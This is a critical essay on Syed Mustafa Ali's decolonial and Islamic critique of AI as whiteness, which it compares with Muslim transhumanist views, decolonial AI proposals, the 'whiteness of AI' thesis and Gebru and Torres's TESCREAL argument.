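Ali is not entirely satisfied with Hickman. He objects that Hickman treats every religion's account of the last days as a fantasy, says nothing about the Crusades, and assumes that other peoples lost faith in a God beyond the world as Europeans did. Ali points out that the Andalusian mystic Ibn 'Arabi held God to be both beyond the world and present in it. The objection to "fantasy" is awkward for Ali, because he explains Christian prophecy largely by its political uses, and a Christian reader could ask him to treat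 Christianity with the courtesy he wants for Islam.

The paper's main conclusion depends on the Great Chain of Being, an old picture of all beings as a ladder with God at the top. Ali argues that whiteness is moving from the human rung, which others now contest, to the posthuman rung, which for his purposes means AI. Since God occupies the top, he concludes that whiteness in the form of AI "is attempting to occupy 'the God-spot'".

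The medieval ladder had several ranks of angels above humans, so moving up one rung would not reach the top. It is also unclear why the posthuman should mean AI. Someone who wants to upload their mind hopes to become a machine, but an engineer who trains a language model stays human and may lose a job to it. Ali mentions the scholars Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora, in whose account white people remain the humans and machines take over the subhuman place at the bottom of the ladder, whereas Ali puts machines at the top. Each account may be right about some machines, theirs about warehouse robots and his about programs that advise on parole, but Ali doesn't offer evidence for choosing between them.

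### Is AI a tool of white supremacy?

Two other critics reach conclusions close to Ali's. In *Artificial Whiteness* (2020), Yarden Katz calls AI both a tool of a white supremacist order and an ideology as vague and changeable as whiteness. In *Resisting AI* (2022), Dan McQuillan describes AI as a "supercharged bureaucracy" that intensifies everyday cruelties, for instance in welfare systems. Ali suggests going further and thinking of AI "as white supremacy", a new form of whiteness. He likes this reading partly because it raises the question of whether anyone can decolonise AI at all.

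The difference matters in practice because people can take a tool from its owner or put it to another use. But if AI is white supremacy, a clinic in Kampala that uses software to read X-rays is extending white supremacy, whatever happens to its patients. Katz's and McQuillan's versions let us consider first what happens to the patients, which is a good reason to prefer them.

Ali also objects to McQuillan's claim that AI is not an apocalyptic technology, arguing that questions of sovereignty can become apocalyptic in a crisis. He may be right, but McQuillan's claim is much easier to investigate, because welfare offices keep records and people appeal against their decisions.

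Elsewhere in the paper, Ali criticises Jasmina Tacheva and Srividya Ramasubramanian for describing an "AI Empire" that AI itself holds together. He says this obscures the people involved, who occupy very different positions in the world system. He is right, but his own claim that whiteness is "attempting to morph" into AI also obscures the people who fund AI and hire the engineers.

Ali's suggestion that AI can be apocalyptic in the older sense of the word, which comes from the Greek for uncovering, is more modest and more convincing. A system that learns from the records of an unequal society will reproduce its patterns, making them visible to anyone who looks critically. If a program trained on a company's past hiring marks down applications from women, that is evidence of bias in the company's hiring. Ali also compares the predictions of such systems to prophecies, and asks who gets to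 make them and who decides whether they have come true.

### The Muslim and the Supermuslim

Roy Jackson's *Muslim and Supermuslim* (2020), which Ali criticises in *Muslim, Not Supermuslim*, makes the case for Muslims joining the transhumanists rather than opposing them. Jackson thinks Muslims have contributed very little to the debate because they look for rulings in the Quran, in reports of what Muhammad said and did, and in religious law. He would rather draw on Islamic philosophy, poetry and mysticism. He proposes principles for a future Muslim Transhumanist Association, whose members would work to eliminate suffering, poverty, injustice and death, and use technology to move towards perfection with Muhammad as their guide.

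Ali argues that this assimilates Islam to a white project, whether or not Jackson intends it. Jackson writes "we want Islam to be taken seriously", and Ali asks by whom, if not by transhumanists. Ali also points out that Jackson defines transhumanism by an endless capacity for self-transcendence and a "god-like" character. This definition doesn't mention genetics or robotics, and it would fit Sufism, the mystical tradition in Islam, about as well, so almost any Muslim mystic would count as a forerunner of transhumanism.

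Much of the dispute concerns Muhammad Iqbal, the poet and philosopher of British India. Iqbal wanted people to strengthen the self, which he called *khudi*, instead of dissolving it in God. Jackson finds this close to Friedrich Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, or "overman", and thinks the two ideas converge in the transhuman. Ali replies that scholars dispute whether Nietzsche's overman has anything to do with transhumanism, and that Iqbal also drew on Henri Bergson, Whitehead and Islamic thought. Nietzsche also endorsed a hierarchy of races, which Ali is sure Iqbal would have rejected.

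Ali's best point is that the Sufis' "Perfect Human" is a finite person who has purified the heart, which an implant does not do. Jackson comes close to conceding this when he calls Iqbal's ideal a "constrained transcendence" and asks whether he is pushing his analogies too far.

Jackson could also point out that Ibn Rushd, one of the thinkers he wants at the "transhumanist table", wrote commentaries on Aristotle, and that Muslims were arguing about how much Greek philosophy Islam could absorb long before anyone spoke of whiteness. Ali responds to this point in a note, saying that medieval Muslims borrowed from a position of power, while Muslims today would be borrowing under the conditions that colonialism left behind. This is a serious reply, but it makes Ali's objection depend on who sets the terms of the borrowing, so a Muslim-run laboratory that chose its own aims might escape it.

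Jackson could respond to the point about Nietzsche's racism by noting that Ali relies on Schmitt and Heidegger, who both joined the Nazi party. Ali has a partial defence, because he uses them to diagnose the modern world and not as models.

Jackson is less convincing when he says that humans will become cyborgs, partly to survive environmental change, and that those who refuse will be "effectively signing their death warrant". Ali rightly suspects technological determinism here. Environmental change may force people to move or to build differently, but it doesn't follow that they must become cyborgs.

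### The war against thinking machines

Ali's own proposal comes from the Butlerian Jihad in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, a long-past war in which people destroyed all their thinking machines. Sci Phi Journal quotes Herbert's glossary, which calls the war a "crusade". Its main rule forbade building any machine "in the likeness of a human mind". According to Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI*, people revolted because they had come to rely too much on machines and a ruling class had grown out of that reliance, not because robots wanted to exterminate them.

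Ali develops the idea in *A Butlerian Hauntology* (2025), whose title borrows Jacques Derrida's word for the way the past haunts the present. He argues that Herbert conflates *jihad* with crusade. *Jihad* means striving, and Muslims use the word for moral effort as well as war. The distinction matters to Ali because, in his account of history, a crusade is a war waged by conquerors. At the end of the 2024 paper, "the machine" launches crusades, and "the wretched of the earth", Fanon's phrase for the colonised, respond with jihad.

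The article traces Herbert's war to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which includes a "Book of the Machines" about the danger that machines will evolve and dominate people. Ali looks at what Butler assumed about class and race, then turns to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s, often to protect their wages.

Ali's idea of a Butlerian Jihad is most naturally read as organised refusal of particular systems. A town might turn down face recognition, for example, or warehouse workers might strike against software that sets their pace. He intends more than a literary comparison, because he wants to motivate an Islamicate response to AI and asks what it might mean to "call for and enact" a Butlerian Jihad today. But he seems unlikely to want every computer smashed, since he is helping to write an Open University module on the ethics of AI and his earlier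 proposal was for a qualified "de-computerisation". He also wants to recast Luddism along "fugitive" lines, a word that recalls people who escaped from slavery and suggests evading a system as well as fighting it. Since "Islamicate" covers everyone in societies shaped by Islam, non-Muslims could take part.

Ali's justification is that AI is a colonising force that the powerful use against the wretched of the earth, including to decide who may die. This describes software that picks bombing targets far better than software that transcribes lectures. A movement that distinguished between the two would have a stronger case than one against AI in general. *Dune* is also a discouraging precedent, because its people got rid of their thinking machines but were still ruled by an emperor and feudal lords.

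### Islamic decoloniality and other Muslim views of AI

These papers are part of a project Ali calls "Islamic decoloniality". In it, he asks decolonial writers to look at history before 1492, to give Muslims a larger part in their accounts, and to stop assuming that reason has replaced religion. Ali taught a short course on it in 2014 in Granada, the last Muslim-ruled city in Spain, which fell in 1492, and repeated the course that winter in Kerala, India. Ali and Shameer KS (2016) discussed the project in *Towards an Islamic Decoloniality*, after Ali gave a keynote in Calicut for the Students Islamic Organization.

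Ali's later talks include "A Muslim's Guide to AI" (2023) and "How (not) to think about Islam and AI", an online keynote for a science and technology festival in Kerala in August 2025. About 200 technology practitioners attended in person. In 2026 he gave two lectures at Cambridge on Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI.

Other Muslim scholars find more room for AI. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, looks for a path between cynicism and optimism, using principles of Islamic law such as the public interest and blocking the means to harm. On this view, software may help organise collections of religious texts, but it can't lead prayers, because that takes a believer with sincere intentions.

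Abdelnour also considers whether AI could take God's place, but answers differently from Ali. For Abdelnour, using an intelligent tool is not *shirk*, the sin of giving God a partner, though treating its output as absolute moral guidance might come close. A careful user can therefore avoid the danger. Ali sees the place of God as a political position, and one user's care doesn't change who holds it. Both could be right, since someone can refuse to revere a machine and still have their benefits claim decided by one.

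Yusuf Çelik, whose work Abdelnour summarises, is even less worried about AI. He draws on Ibn 'Arabi, the mystic Ali cites against Hickman, and argues that humans are distinctive because they respond to God's love through vulnerability and moral struggle. In his view, they would remain distinctive even if a machine could outthink them.

Abdelnour's historical example is a problem for Ali. The ninth-century mathematician al-Khwārizmī, whose name gave us the word "algorithm", developed his methods partly to divide inheritances as the Quran requires. So some of computing's roots lie in Muslim religious life, two centuries before the Crusades. Ali could reply that modern computing broke with that tradition, but a similar break could have separated it from the crusaders.

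Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, holds a view closer to Ali's. In *The Future and the Artificial* (2024), he describes a good future as one where individuals and communities can still refuse AI in their products, services and institutions. This is a much more modest demand than a Butlerian Jihad, and a legislature could write it into law, for instance by giving patients the right to see a human doctor.

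## Decolonial AI and the TESCREAL critique

The right to refuse AI that Chaudhary wants would do little about the systems people still use. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) want researchers to change how they build those systems. Mohamed and Isaac worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind and Png at Oxford, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry. All three share much of Ali's vocabulary but are far more hopeful than he is.

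### Reforming AI from the inside

Mohamed and colleagues use "algorithmic coloniality" for the ways algorithms continue colonial patterns of power. One of their examples is an American program that used past spending on patients' care to select who would get extra medical care. Because less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program turned them down more often. They also discuss the poorly paid people who label data for AI companies, many of them in former colonies. On international rules, they note that India, Indonesia and South Africa refused in 2019 to sign a declaration on data flows that the three countries thought ignored their interests.

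Developers could fix the medical program without colonial history, by making it predict illness instead of cost. The history is more useful for understanding "ethics dumping", where a company does abroad what the law or public opinion would stop it doing at home. Mohamed and colleagues say that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there, and meant to use them later in Britain and the US. Colonial rule may help to explain why some countries have weak regulators. But the Kenyan election came after both the Brexit referendum and Trump's first victory, so Cambridge Analytica can't have been testing its tools there for either campaign.

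Their remedy starts with "critical technical practice", the computer scientist Philip Agre's term for engineers questioning their own assumptions as they work. They add "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre learn from people at the periphery. For example, users of a program that scored comments for toxicity exposed its faults, and the developers documented improvements in later versions. They also want researchers to support groups such as Data for Black Lives. They suggest that AI could help with decolonisation, and cite researchers who used it to look for racial disparities in psychiatric care.

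Ali's early advice to design with and for people at the periphery is close to this. The difference grew as he came to doubt that anyone could decolonise computing and began to recommend less computing.

Mohamed and colleagues cite Ali twice, each time for the 2016 essay and in a list of names. One list puts Ali next to Dourish and Mainwaring as established research, although Ali wrote the essay partly to criticize those two for not going far enough. Mohamed and colleagues don't discuss any of Ali's arguments, and there is little sign that the essay shaped their own. A simpler explanation for the similarities is that they and Ali had all read Quijano, Wallerstein and Fanon.

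### Resemblance without citation

Rachel Adams, a researcher based in South Africa, comes closer to Ali's doubts. In *Can artificial intelligence be decolonized?* (2021), Adams treats AI ethics itself as a colonial way of thinking and criticises AI for dividing people along racial lines. Ali had asked the title's question about computing a year earlier. Adams cites Mohamed and colleagues and two of Ali's main sources, Quijano and Grosfoguel, but nothing by Ali.

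Adams and Ali may have had some indirect contact. Adams mentions a Cambridge seminar on the history of AI, and the seminar's website includes a profile of Ali (University of Cambridge, *Dr Syed Mustafa Ali*). One could have influenced the other, but people who start from the same books often reach similar questions independently.

Adams also cites the literature on intelligence testing under colonial rule and segregation, which is mostly absent from Ali's work. It includes Simon Biesheuvel's *African Intelligence*, which the South African Institute of Race Relations published in 1943. This literature is a promising place to look for a link between colonialism and AI, because AI researchers inherited the idea that intelligence can be measured and compared. Adams doesn't reject AI altogether, and considers it important that data scientists build tools for African languages.

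Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal also take a position close to Ali's in *The Whiteness of AI*. They argue that people who associate intelligence, professionalism and power with whiteness will picture a machine with those qualities as white, and they found examples among humanoid robots, chatbots, stock images and films. A psychologist could test this claim about how people imagine AI by asking them to draw or describe a clever machine and a stupid one. Ali's suggestion that AI is itself a form of white supremacy is a much stronger claim.

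Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) argues against Cave and Dihal that the essence of AI is "the automation of mathematics and logic", not white oppression. This mostly fails as a reply to them, because a picture of a robot can be racially loaded regardless of the mathematics the robot runs on. The objection works better against Ali. Multiplying matrices isn't a racial act, so a critic who calls AI white supremacy has to point to what people do with the results.

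### Ali on the history and ethics of AI

Ali has since worked with historians on how anything colonial got into computers, a question that decolonial computing left open. Ali co-wrote *An introduction to the history of AI* (2023), which opens a journal issue that grew out of the Cambridge seminar. The paper uses Michel Foucault's method of genealogy, tracing many tangled lines of descent without expecting to find an essence at the start. It therefore doesn't look for a single origin of AI in Turing's work of 1950 or the Dartmouth summer workshop of 1956. Genealogy is a surprising choice for Ali, who had faulted postcolonial computing for depending on Foucault. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that computing is "colonial through and through".

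The authors argue that the "Information Age" is an extension of a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s, and mention that the verb "manage" entered English in the middle of that century. The word's date is weak evidence that management began then, because officials in Egypt and China were counting, taxing and conscripting large populations long before the 1500s.

Some of the articles they introduce offer better evidence. Sananda Sahoo traces biometrics in India from the research of Thomas Nelson Annandale and P.C. Mahalanobis in the early twentieth century to Aadhaar, the world's largest biometric system, which the Indian government launched in 2010. Mahalanobis analysed Annandale's body measurements of Anglo-Indians in Calcutta, and the "Mahalanobis distance" that came from such comparisons is still a common tool in machine learning. Ali's observation that Babbage worked in imperial Britain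 lacked this kind of link. But Mahalanobis later helped plan the economy of independent India, and an independent government built Aadhaar, so people can use a method from colonial anthropology for other purposes, good or bad.

The articles on the Soviet Union complicate Ali's use of whiteness to explain Apocalyptic AI. Soviet philosophy discouraged strong claims that machines might match human intelligence, and researchers there came to see computers as "tools to think with". The Soviet Union was a largely white power with a non-white periphery in Central Asia, yet the idea of a machine successor to humanity had little place in its AI programme. Ali could answer that his theory is about the West, but then something about the West besides whiteness must explain part of Apocalyptic AI.

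In *The (Un)bearable Whiteness of AI Ethics*, Ali, Paragi and colleagues (2024) criticise the people who try to make AI fairer, arguing that AI ethics replaces the questions of whether to build something, and for whose benefit, with the question of how to build it. If a government wanted software to detect lies at the border, ethicists might spend a year making it equally accurate for every nationality without anyone asking whether the border needs it.

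They have the same worry about "pluriversal" ethics, which treats several traditions of thought as equals instead of applying one to everybody. They suggest that such approaches may be little more than "regional dialects" within a language that the powerful have already established. Mohamed and colleagues hope for a pluriversal approach, so the warning applies to them too. It has some force, since two of them worked for a company that makes no sales if the decision is not to build a system.

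Outsiders could investigate how far AI ethics has been captured, for instance by counting the projects that a company's ethics team stopped. The general claim looks too strong. Campaigners and ethicists do ask "whether", and the European Union has banned some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring. Ali's work on the Open University module also suggests that some AI ethics is worth teaching.

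### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a better-known attack on the ideas behind AI. They think seven movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. In 2023 they began using the acronym TESCREAL for these movements, and they published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

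The T in TESCREAL stands for transhumanism. Extropianism was an optimistic early version of it. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to surpass ours, and cosmists want intelligent life to spread through the universe. Rationalism here means a mostly online community devoted to clearer thinking. Effective altruists look for the most efficient ways to do good, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the very distant future. Torres explained in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023) that the acronym was a way to discuss the whole cluster without listing these names.

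*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, traces much of the motivation for AGI to Anglo-American eugenics. In its account, Francis Galton and the first eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within one generation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this second wave and connect the other six movements to it through shared ideas, members and money. They argue that the hope of creating a superior being passed from genetics to machines.

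They also say the old prejudices survived. Their evidence includes offensive remarks by leading figures, support for the political scientist Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism, and a preoccupation with IQ. Finally, they describe the current harms of the race to build AGI, such as environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. They think talk of extinction helps companies avoid responsibility for these harms.

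In 2019, four years before the acronym TESCREAL appeared, Ali treated transhumanism and existential risk as part of one "programmatic trajectory of domination". Gebru and Torres describe utopia and apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin", which is close to Ali's view. Ali's work came first, but that doesn't show that they drew on it, especially as Geraci had set out the religious pattern before any of them.

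### Eugenics or 1492?

Gebru and Torres blame a particular group of people and organisations, and they name the funders, among them Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz. Ali blames a racial order five centuries old, in which these people are only the latest beneficiaries. The two accounts also explain the ideology differently. For Gebru and Torres, one generation passes its ideas to the next. For Ali, a threatened group looks for a new way to stay dominant, which it could do without having read Galton.

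The inheritance is easier to document. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leading figure in Britain's Eugenics Society. However, Globaia's online guide to the argument dates the word to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s, and people can adopt a word thirty years later without sharing its first user's aims. Huxley also co-wrote a book attacking Nazi race theory. Eugenics and white supremacy overlapped a great deal, but a person could hold one and argue against parts of the other, so evidence for Gebru and Torres's history doesn't automatically support Ali's.

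A more serious difficulty is that the goal is older than the movement. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s, but Turing and the founders of AI were already discussing machines that could think like people in the 1950s. Gebru and Torres can reply that they want to explain the present race to build such machines, not the original idea. Their best evidence is the funding, which according to Jaiswal they put at tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires who support these movements or their vision of the future. A historian could examine each company's early funding and ask which investors wanted to help create posthumans and which wanted a financial return. There are no comparable records for checking Ali's claim about White Crisis.

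Religion matters in both critiques, but less in Gebru and Torres's. They point out that the movements, like many religions, have a paradise and a doomsday, but their argument does not depend on the Crusades. Torres also traces the movements to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, whose founder, Nikolai Fedorov, was a devout Orthodox Christian who wanted science to resurrect the dead. Fedorov is good evidence that technological hopes can grow out of Christianity, but he gives little support to Ali's attempt to trace them to the Crusades, because Orthodox Christians remember the crusaders chiefly for sacking Constantinople.

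### Conspiracy, lumping and guilt by origin

James Hughes, the left-wing transhumanist with whom Ali had disagreed about "race war", replied to Gebru and Torres in 2023 with Eli Sennesh. Hughes and Sennesh called the TESCREAL theory a conspiracy framework, in which Silicon Valley elites and a global network of institutions promote a toxic bundle of ideas. They also objected to the way it linked those ideas to eugenics, racism and right-wing politics.

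But Gebru and Torres's argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy. Jaiswal reports that they think these ideologies drive the race to build AGI even though not everyone working on it subscribes to them. People can read the same books and apply for the same grants without conspiring. The charge of conspiracy hardly applies to Ali's account, which doesn't involve a network of donors or require anyone to know what they are doing.

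In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan raises a different problem by asking whether the label is informative at all. The writer R.U. Sirius, who has long moved in transhumanist circles, interviewed Torres and wondered how many people really accept the whole bundle. Sirius has usually doubted that people should take such ideas so seriously. The acronym may cover both someone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets and someone who wants to upload their mind, though the two may have little in common.

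Gleiberman argues in *Effective Altruism* that this variety is deliberate. On this view, effective altruism is a "Trojan horse" whose leaders and funders use it, along with their emphasis on preventing disasters, to make transhumanism look like a natural extension of foreign aid. If true, this would answer the objection, but it is a claim about what particular people intended and needs support from letters, minutes or grant records. It is also not a criticism of donors who only wanted to buy the nets.

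A survey could help settle whether the seven views form a real bundle. They do if people who hold one view are much more likely than similar people to hold the others, but they are mainly a list if most of those people hold only one or two.

This objection applies more strongly to Ali than to Gebru and Torres. "TESCREAL" covers seven movements, most of them small, whereas "whiteness" has to cover crusaders, Kant, Californian engineers and people who fear extinction. Defining whiteness as a position of power helps only if someone can say who occupies that position and what they do in it.

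Another objection is that the critique assigns guilt by origin. Galton did pioneering work on correlation, but a nurse who correlates blood pressure with salt intake is not practising eugenics. Gebru and Torres answer that the attitudes continued along with the ideas. This is the right kind of answer, but it makes their case depend more on recent remarks than on the movements' ancestry. Those remarks are damning for the people who made them, but they are weaker evidence about everyone else in the seven movements.

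This objection is harder for Ali to answer, because the idea that a thing's origin helps determine what it is goes back to Ali's doctoral thesis. To answer it, Ali has to show that the racial ranking still operates in today's systems. Mohamed and colleagues' medical program is a good example of such evidence, and it doesn't depend on any theory of AI's essence.

### Smaller systems or fewer of them

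Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on systems that are supposed to do everything and to build "well-defined, well-scoped" ones instead. They argue that nobody can properly test a system with no stated purpose. Engineers can measure how often a program built to read X-rays makes mistakes, because it has only one task. This is a good argument against selling a general-purpose system as safe for every use, but a weaker one against building it, because a hospital can test such a system on X-rays before using it to read them. The hospital still can't vouch for the many other uses people will find for the same system.

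A narrow purpose does little to reassure Ali. Police face recognition has a well-defined purpose, and making it more accurate doesn't make it harmless. Gebru and Torres could reply that they also ask for systems that put people's safety first, which would rule out many police uses. But they still expect researchers to keep building AI, whereas Ali wants reparations and, in some places, less computing. An engineer could follow Gebru and Torres's advice by changing projects, while Ali's proposals would need action from governments, including several that have never agreed to pay reparations for colonialism.
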